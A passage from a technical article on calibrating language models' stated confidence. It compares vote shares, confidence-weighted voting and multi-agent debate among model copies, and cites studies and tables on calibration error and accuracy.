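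| Method | Five A | Four A, one B | Three A, two B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote share | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Winner's mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted vote share | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| All-sample average | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

When four of five samples choose the same answer, using the all-sample average instead of the winning answer's mean confidence has the same effect as a slope of 0.43. The weighted vote share is useful for choosing an answer but is a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, because it is 1 whenever all the samples agree, even if each states a confidence of only 0.3.

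The all-sample average is the closest of these to an averaged forecast, because each sample can be treated as a forecast of whether A is correct. A sample that gives B a confidence of 0.8 leaves at most 0.2 for A. If A and B are the only options, it leaves exactly 0.2, and counting that 0.2 raises the average from 0.72 to 0.76. The winner's mean confidence leaves out this sample, which is the least favorable to A.

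A user can avoid guessing the missing number by having the model state its confidence in several candidate answers in each sample. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that listing confidences this way reduces calibration error. It also cites later work in which the listed confidences often added up to more than 1 and the model remained overconfident.

### Why averaging doesn't remove shared overconfidence

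If a model states 0.9 for every answer but is right 60% of the time, the winning answer's mean confidence is 0.9 however many samples are averaged. The all-sample average equals the vote share multiplied by that mean confidence, so it lowers the stated confidence most when the samples disagree most, and not at all when they all agree. But samples can agree on a wrong answer. Ding found that, on a hard test, gpt-4.1's answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong almost half the time.

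Samples can all agree on a wrong answer to easier questions, too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 TriviaQA questions, then drew three more samples per question from each model. All three repeated the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

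The all-sample average can also be too low. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's winning answers had a mean vote share of 0.84 but were right 92% of the time. If the model had stated a confidence of 0.9 in every sample, the all-sample average would have been about 0.76.

### The numbers that models state

Early findings on the reliability of these numbers were mixed. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that a chat model's stated confidence can be more reliable than the probabilities it assigns to its own words. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that models were usually overconfident. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of five.

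Newer models still favor a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and it got 79% of those questions right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and it got 85% of those questions right.

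If every sample states 95, averaging has no effect. Asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead made stated confidence slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model tested. On a scale from 60 to 100, responses still clustered near the top.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words. The stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and by at least 0.2 for 4% to 9% of answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that larger models' stated confidence changes less with such rewordings.

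How a model is asked for its confidence can also shift that confidence overall. DeepSeek Flash was well calibrated when it stated its confidence along with the answer, with a calibration error of 0.029. When it was asked to judge the same answers in a separate call, its confidence averaged 0.78, although 91% of the answers were right.

### Calibration before and after averaging

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how training and averaging affect calibration. They tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions. Before further training, the model's average calibration error was 0.34 on mathematics and 0.47 on general questions.

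Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers barely helped on mathematics, where the error fell to 0.32, and raised it to 0.52 on general questions. A method called RLCR also subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a model that is right 60% of the time does best by stating a confidence of 0.60. This lowered the errors to 0.14 and 0.31.

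After RLCR, the model still stated few different confidences, and training can only reward the ones it tries. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before RLCR that trained the model on its own responses with new confidences. Each new confidence was halfway between the model's success rate over 50 samples of the question and the outcome of that response. With this stage, the errors after RLCR were 0.09 and 0.18.

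The table compares single samples with the winner's mean confidence. Each question had four samples, except for 32 on the three AIME sets.

| Training and questions | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, voted | Calibration error, single | Calibration error, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, mathematics | 65.3% | 70.9% | 0.145 | 0.176 |
| RLCR, general | 44.0% | 44.8% | 0.312 | 0.305 |
| Added stage and RLCR, mathematics | 67.2% | 72.3% | 0.086 | 0.097 |
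| Added stage and RLCR, general | 45.7% | 47.2% | 0.182 | 0.182 |

On general questions, averaging barely changed the calibration error. For the model trained with RLCR alone, nearly all of that error was overconfidence. Judging by the figures, its average confidence was about 75% both before and after averaging, while its accuracy was below 45%.

On mathematics, voting made the answers more accurate, but calibration got worse. One likely reason is that the model was already underconfident on easier sets such as MATH-500, so higher accuracy widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The AIME sets also have only 30 questions each, and with so few voted answers, chance makes the measured error larger.

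### What more samples add

Averaging can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the winning answer's mean confidence with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. Going from one sample to eight raised this rate from 71% to 81% in mathematics, from 74% to 78% in other sciences, and from 69% to 73% in the humanities.

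Adding the vote share helped more. Del and colleagues took the midpoint between the vote share and the winner's mean confidence, which would be 0.85 in the four-to-one example. With two samples, the midpoint scored 84%, 80% and 75% in the same three areas, higher than either measure alone scored with eight samples. Disagreement between samples seems to reflect some uncertainty that the stated confidence doesn't.

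Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from the same midpoint. It improved DeepSeek's Brier score from 0.042 to 0.040 and worsened Sonnet's from 0.049 to 0.069, but each model made so few errors that both changes could be due to chance.

### Does weighting votes by confidence help?

Weighting the votes can change which answer wins. If a model is right 60% of the time on a two-option question, an unweighted vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, calculate that fewer than ten would be enough if right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones.

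Stated confidences rarely differ that much. If they all lie between 0.8 and 1, no vote can count more than 1.25 times as much as another. With eight samples, weights in this range can break a tie, but they can't make an answer with fewer votes beat the one with the most.

Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore gave each vote a weight of e^(c/T), where c is the confidence and T controls how much differences in confidence matter. They chose T separately for each model and type of confidence, using a tenth of the questions. If confidence runs from 0 to 100 and T is 1, a sample at 95 counts 148 times as much as one at 90. If T is 10, it counts 1.65 times as much.

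The tests covered nine open models and about 17,000 questions. The table shows the results with ten samples per question. The last column gives the number of samples that a plain vote needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Relative gain in accuracy | Plain votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.8% | 14.6 |
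| Probability of writing "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 1.1% | 18.6 |

The best method uses the model's internal probability of a word, which some services do not reveal. Using confidence only to break ties raised accuracy by 0.7%, so much of the method's gain came from close votes. Choosing the single most confident sample instead lowered accuracy by 4.5%. When the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, leaving T at 1 lowered accuracy by 1.4%.

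Well-calibrated confidence was not necessarily useful for weighting votes. The 0-or-1 ratings had the lowest calibration error after rescaling but helped voting least. Suppose a model states 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones, and is right at those rates. It is perfectly calibrated, but all samples on a given question get the same weight, so weighting does not change the vote. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, confidence stated from 0 to 100 was higher for the right answer only 56% of the time, compared with 62% for the best method.

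Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with plain voting for each model configuration and test. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain vote. Weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of the 65,576 problem-method pairs, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

The weights came from signals such as word probabilities, response length and hedging phrases, not stated percentages, so the study is indirect evidence about stated confidence.

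The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Althoubi's figures imply that weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on average. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a 0.4% relative gain from stated confidence, which is about 0.3 percentage points for a model with 75% accuracy. Althoubi's test could hardly have confirmed a gain this small. Even if every changed decision were an improvement, a combination would have needed at least 13 changes to pass the test, and the average combination had fewer than four. Taubenfeld and colleagues could detect small gains because they pooled about 150,000 model-question pairs.

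Whether weighting helps may also depend on the models and signals. Four of Althoubi's eight configurations used long reasoning and already got about 95% of single answers right on MATH-500, which left weighting little room to improve accuracy. When Althoubi fitted a combination of signals to outcomes, a higher probability for the words of the final answer counted against that answer in all four reasoning configurations, but in its favor in three of the other four. A weight that helps one model could therefore harm another.

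For most users, a plain vote is a reasonable default. Weighting is worth trying when the samples are expensive, the model's word probabilities are available, and some questions have known answers that can be used to choose T.

### Which way to correct

The winning answer's mean confidence usually needs to be lowered, although the same model can need its confidence raised on some questions and lowered on others. The table shows results for single samples, which averaging would probably change little. Gemini's slope applies after confidences of 1.00 are capped at 0.99.

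| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Share right | Slope needed, anchor 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, three tests, when it states 95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three tests, when it states 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B after RLCR, factual questions (NQOpen) | 0.76 | 0.23 | None works |
| DeepSeek Flash, TriviaQA, asked separately | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.85 |

A positive slope alone cannot correct Qwen3-8B's confidence on NQOpen, because shrinking toward 50% never moves a confidence from above 50% to below it. It is better to shrink confidence in an answer toward the model's accuracy on similar questions, which requires an intercept as well as a slope.

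The evidence supports shrinking for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the questions in the table, and for Qwen3-8B on hard questions. On TriviaQA, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 needed little correction when they stated their confidence along with the answer. Extremizing suits DeepSeek Flash when it is asked for its confidence separately, and Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 after RLCR. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. A slope fitted on one set would therefore worsen the confidences on the other.

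Without known answers, the all-sample average is a safer starting point than the winning answer's mean confidence because it at least reflects disagreement among the samples. A user who has known answers can fit a correction, but should check the grading first. When Meyer and colleagues reviewed the answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. A correction fitted without that review would have treated those grading errors as overconfidence.

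## Debate among copies of one model

The averages and votes discussed so far use samples generated independently. In a debate, each copy of a model answers a question alone, then reads the other copies' answers and reasoning before answering again. After one or more of these rounds, a program takes the most common final answer or averages the final probabilities. Discussion can help if one copy's answer includes something relevant that the others left out, but it also makes the final answers more alike, so their spread no longer shows how uncertain the model was at the start.

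### Agreement before and after discussion

Suppose three copies each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. They all agree on 28% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right 77% of the time. If the copies then discuss their answers and the odd one out always adopts the majority's answer, every vote becomes unanimous, but the answer is right only 65% of the time, as often as the majority was before the discussion. A user who still gives a unanimous answer a 77% chance of being right will be overconfident.

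*TRACE* (2026) recommends treating agreement after a debate among copies of one model as nearly uninformative unless outside checks or other evidence support it. That goes slightly too far in this example, because the final answer keeps the information in the first majority, although the discussion adds none.

Real debates can come close to this pattern. For each of three open models, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies with a control in which each copy reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points relative to the control. Compared with a plain vote, it raised accuracy by only about one point in two models and by less in the third. In longer debates, the effective number of independent voters fell toward one.

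Initial disagreement is useful information, but discussion can quickly erase it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different companies to judge whether computer programs were correct. On 291 programs, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2% but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Before discussion, at least one model dissented on about two thirds of the panel's errors, but after three rounds every wrong verdict was unanimous.

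Persuasion explains little of this. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without seeing each other's verdicts, unanimity rose 80% as much as when they could see them. Peer messages seem to matter more among copies of small models. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran three rounds with ten copies of one model. On difficult arithmetic problems, 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's copies agreed on the leading answer after debate, compared with 47% after reconsidering alone. Ministral 3 8B was an exception, with debate lowering agreement among its copies on the same problems from 55% to 42%.

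A vote share taken after discussion usually needs more shrinking than one taken before. A user who wants a probability should save the answers given before discussion and fit any correction separately for each stage.

### Why discussion may not raise average accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe a simple model in which discussion leaves the copies' expected accuracy unchanged. Each copy starts with some points for every possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the points. (Formally, the copy draws its answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which the points define, and then draws an answer.) After each round, a copy adds one point to an answer for every copy that gave it, including itself:

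new belief = (points for the correct answer + number of correct copies) / (total points + number of copies)

Suppose three copies each start with three points for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so their belief in the correct answer is 0.60. The table shows what can happen in one round.

| Copies that answer correctly | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |
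| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 0.60, the same as the starting belief. This holds for any starting belief p. With N copies, an average of Np answer correctly, so on average a share p of the N points they add goes to the correct answer, and the expected share stays at p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Individual debates move toward or away from the truth, but the movements cancel on average.

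The theorem concerns the accuracy of an average copy, but a vote among the copies can become slightly less accurate after discussion. In the example, the vote is right 64.8% of the time before discussion and 64.2% after one round. When most of the first answers happen to be wrong, the copies' beliefs move toward the wrong answer, and the vote loses more accuracy in those cases than it gains in the others.

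### The experiments behind the theory

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of each of two small models on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The table gives average accuracy when each copy reads all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
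| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting alone gave better results than debate, and longer debates did worse. But Qwen's gap between voting and debate at two rounds comes entirely from one set of 100 arithmetic questions. Without that set, Qwen averages 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting, while voting still leads for Llama, by 69.7% to 67.2%. With three copies of GPT-4 on four question sets, voting and debate differed by at most about 1.5 points.

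The direct evidence for a martingale is mixed. Choi and colleagues took several debates on formal logic questions and ran the next round of each five times, and average accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of its previous value. But over a full debate on formal logic, the average accuracy of Qwen's copies fell from 49% in the first recorded round to 40% in the fifth. On arithmetic, a single Qwen copy was right 81% of the time, but the copies in a debate averaged only 54% in the first recorded round. If that round came after the first exchange, most of the drop in accuracy happened before the accuracy curves begin.

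Discussion would help if copies kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues made every copy keep any correct answer it gave, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This rule requires knowing the correct answer, so the result shows only how much debate could improve accuracy. Two practical versions, which favored the majority's answer, reached about 76% after two rounds, slightly below a plain vote.

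### Where real debates depart from the model

The martingale result assumes that all copies start with the same beliefs and read every answer, or that they split into separate groups that each meet these conditions. The result can fail when each copy reads only some of the other copies' answers. It also assumes that a copy gives every answer the same weight, regardless of the reasoning behind it. A real copy can find a correct argument more convincing than a wrong one, which would raise average accuracy, or accept a fluent but mistaken argument, which would lower it.

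Real copies also converge much faster than the model predicts. In the example with three points against two, the predicted chance that two copies agree rises from 52% to 54% after one round and would reach only about 59% after unlimited rounds. Real copies are nearly unanimous after a single exchange, which suggests that they defer to the majority far more strongly than the model assumes.

Such deference changes the copies' average accuracy but not the result of the vote. If all three copies adopt the first majority's answer, their average accuracy rises from 60% to 65% on questions they usually get right, and falls from 40% to 35% on questions they usually get wrong. A debate can therefore seem to improve individual copies even though the user could have got the same answer by taking a vote at the start.

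Bertalanič and Fortuna found that on difficult multiple-choice questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 12.9% of their correct answers after reading their peers' responses and fixed 18.9% of their wrong ones. The rate of fixing was higher but applied to fewer answers, because most were correct to begin with. At these rates, gains and losses cancel when 59% of answers are correct. The final vote was right 61% of the time, so the copies' average accuracy on these questions may indeed have behaved almost like a martingale. On arithmetic, Ministral's copies departed far from the martingale model, abandoning 70% of their correct answers and fixing only 10.7% of their wrong ones.

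Reconsidering alone worked at least as well as debate in all six combinations of model and question set, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The models were small, and each copy saw only shortened versions of the other copies' reasons, so debate may work better with stronger models that see the full arguments.

Batra and colleagues found a sign that copies often decide before they have worked through the arguments in writing. In cases where a copy of Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer, they forced it to answer before it could write any new reasoning. The forced answer matched its eventual answer 65% of the time in debates, compared with 22% when copies reconsidered alone. The other copies' reasons still had more influence than their answers alone.

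### Shared and split documents

Copies can learn more from discussion if they have read different documents. InfoDelphi, a forecasting system by Li and colleagues, tests this with three agents and two rounds. All three agents receive the half of the documents that best matches the question, and the system divides the rest among them. In the first round, each agent forecasts alone. In the second, it reads the others' reasons and the full text of any document they cited, but not their probabilities.

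In the ordinary debate used for comparison, all three agents have every document and see each other's probabilities. The table gives Brier scores before and after applying the shrinkage rule with its anchor at 0.30.

| Panel | Polymarket, before | Polymarket, after | FutureX, before | FutureX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared documents, ordinary debate | 0.1815 | 0.1650 | 0.2433 | 0.2064 |
| Split documents, no discussion | 0.1698 | 0.1596 | | |
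| Split documents, discussion | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.2212 | 0.2006 |

Before the forecasts were shrunk, the panel with split documents clearly did better. Most of its advantage on Polymarket was present without discussion. Discussion improved the score by only another 0.0051, which could be due to chance.

Unlike ordinary debate, InfoDelphi both splits the documents among agents and hides the agents' probabilities from one another. To test the effect of hiding the probabilities alone, Li and colleagues gave every agent all the documents and let the agents exchange only reasons with citations. On Polymarket, this panel scored 0.1649, almost the same as the 0.1647 with split documents, so hiding the probabilities was enough to produce nearly all of the improvement over ordinary debate. On FutureX, it scored 0.2426, hardly better than ordinary debate and significantly worse than the 0.2212 with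 split documents. Which change matters therefore differs between the two sets, and it would be wrong to credit split documents with the whole improvement.

Disagreement among the agents changed as Li and colleagues expected. It started at similar levels in both kinds of panel, but after one exchange it fell by about three quarters in the panels with shared documents and much less in those with split documents. The agents with shared documents also ended with almost perfectly correlated errors, so averaging could cancel almost none of the error.

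Using spread to choose a correction can be misleading, because the same amount of spread can come from noise in one system and separate evidence in another. The two systems here started with similar levels of disagreement. When the agents shared documents, the initial disagreement came only from the model's randomness. When the documents were split among the agents, 72% of the initial disagreement remained after Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so most of it came from what the agents had read.

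Discussion can correct errors that a slope cannot, as it did on a question about whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. Two agents gave 0.97 because they had read about the summit in August, and the third gave 0.03 because that summit had taken place before the question opened. Their average was 0.66, which a slope of √3 would have raised to 0.75, but no further meeting took place. After reading the third agent's reasons, the other two checked the dates and lowered their forecasts to 0.07 and 0.08, while the third moved only to 0.04.

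Discussion can also strengthen a shared mistake. Three agents gave probabilities of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.27 that Jaelan Phillips would change teams before a trade deadline in American football. He was traded, but none of the agents' documents had mentioned a possible trade. After discussion, all three forecasts were between 0.12 and 0.14. The agents had found no new evidence, but their forecasts had moved closer together and further from 0.5.

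### Did split evidence justify extremizing?

For calibrated forecasters, private evidence is a reason to extremize the average. In InfoDelphi, this effect should be clearest in the panel that had split documents but no discussion, because its members had not yet shared their private evidence. Shrinking still improved that panel's score from 0.1698 to 0.1596, a larger gain (0.0102) than after discussion (0.0072).

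The overlap in what the agents read helps explain why. Each agent read about two thirds of the documents, and any two agents had three quarters of their reading in common. With that much overlap, the partial-information model for human forecasters gives a multiplier of only about 1.2 if the documents hold a small part of all the relevant evidence. If an AI model's overconfidence alone required a slope of 0.5, the combined slope would be about 0.6. The average would still need to be made less extreme, but by less than if the agents had all read the same documents.

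The two slopes that Li and colleagues fitted to forecasts made after discussion are consistent with this, since both are well below 1. But by then the agents had shared much of what they knew, as teams of superforecasters do, so there was already less reason to extremize. Fitting a slope and an intercept to the forecasts from before the discussion would test the effect of private evidence more directly. Better-calibrated agents with less overlap in what they know might still need a slope above 1.

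Shrinking also removed more than half of the split panel's advantage over ordinary debate. The gap fell from 0.0168 to 0.0075 on Polymarket and from 0.0221 to 0.0058 on FutureX, and neither remaining gap is statistically significant. After shrinking, ordinary debate beat a constant forecast at the base rate on both sets. Much of the apparent failure of discussion was overconfidence, which a user could correct afterwards. The split panel still ranked questions better on both sets.

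### Confidence during a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured confidence directly by having identical copies argue opposite sides of policy questions. They used ten models and six topics. After each of three speeches, each copy privately stated its probability of winning. Since only one side can win, the two probabilities should add up to 100% and average 50%.

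The copies' average estimate of their chance of winning started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. In 35% of the debates, both copies ended above 75%. Telling the copies that their chance was exactly 50% lowered the starting average to 50.0%, but it still rose to 57.1%. Reading an opponent's arguments made the copies more confident overall, even though they could not both have become more likely to win.

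These numbers measure each copy's confidence that it will win with its assigned side, not that an answer is true, so copies answering a factual question together may not become overconfident by the same amount. A user should still convert both sides' probabilities to the same claim before averaging them. If each copy gives itself a 75% chance of winning, the first copy's chance is 75% by its own estimate and 25% by its opponent's, which averages to 50%. Averaging the two figures as stated would give both copies a 75% chance, even though only one can win.

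*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studies a task closer to ordinary question answering. Three GPT-5.5 agents read the same evidence and judged whether it supported a claim. One agent was told to be skeptical, one to defend the claim, and one to check its coverage. Their second-round arguments added little to what they had already written. An agent's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether its verdict was correct.

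Discussion may still have made the confidences slightly more useful. A correct verdict had a higher confidence than a wrong one 53.5% of the time before discussion and 60.6% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. But the confidences remained poorly calibrated. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, less often than the 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Making the confidences more or less extreme cannot correct this reversal, because it leaves their order unchanged. A user would do better to give nearly every verdict the same probability, close to the panel's overall accuracy on similar claims.

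By contrast, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that confidence in their smaller models separated right answers from wrong ones less well after debate. Every configuration was also severely overconfident. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it is not established whether debate makes stated confidence more or less informative. Neither study supports treating higher confidence after a debate as new evidence.

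### When discussion corrects errors

The case for debate is strongest when one copy can make an argument that the others can check. Suppose two copies say that 91 is a prime number and a third points out that 7 × 13 = 91. The others can verify the multiplication, so the third copy's answer should win even though it started in the minority. The agent that noticed the date of the Trump–Putin summit also had a checkable argument.

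New evidence can help much more than further discussion. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared debating teams with and without access to retrieved documents. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Retrieval would also help a single agent, so this comparison supports giving agents evidence more than it supports debate.

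Agents could also share their confidence, so that a well-founded minority answer can carry more weight. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports about 20% more corrected answers in one pairing of two different models. But when the models disagreed, their raw confidences often didn't show which was right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) therefore trains agents to state calibrated confidence and to use it when they revise their answers. For copies of one model, this training matters more than sharing confidence alone, because the copies are likely to be overconfident in the same way.

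An outside check works best before discussion has led the copies to abandon a correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues note that a checker can't find a correct answer if every candidate repeats the same mistake. In Shu's study, the outside check ran each program on some of its tests. Replacing one judge's vote with the test result corrected the panel's verdict in 8 of 2,037 cases before discussion and in none afterwards. The direct benefit was tiny, since the eight cases involved only two programs. It disappeared because one vote can change any panel's majority only when the panel is almost evenly split, and hardly any votes were still close after one round of discussion. A user who can check only some questions should therefore choose those on which the copies' first answers disagreed.
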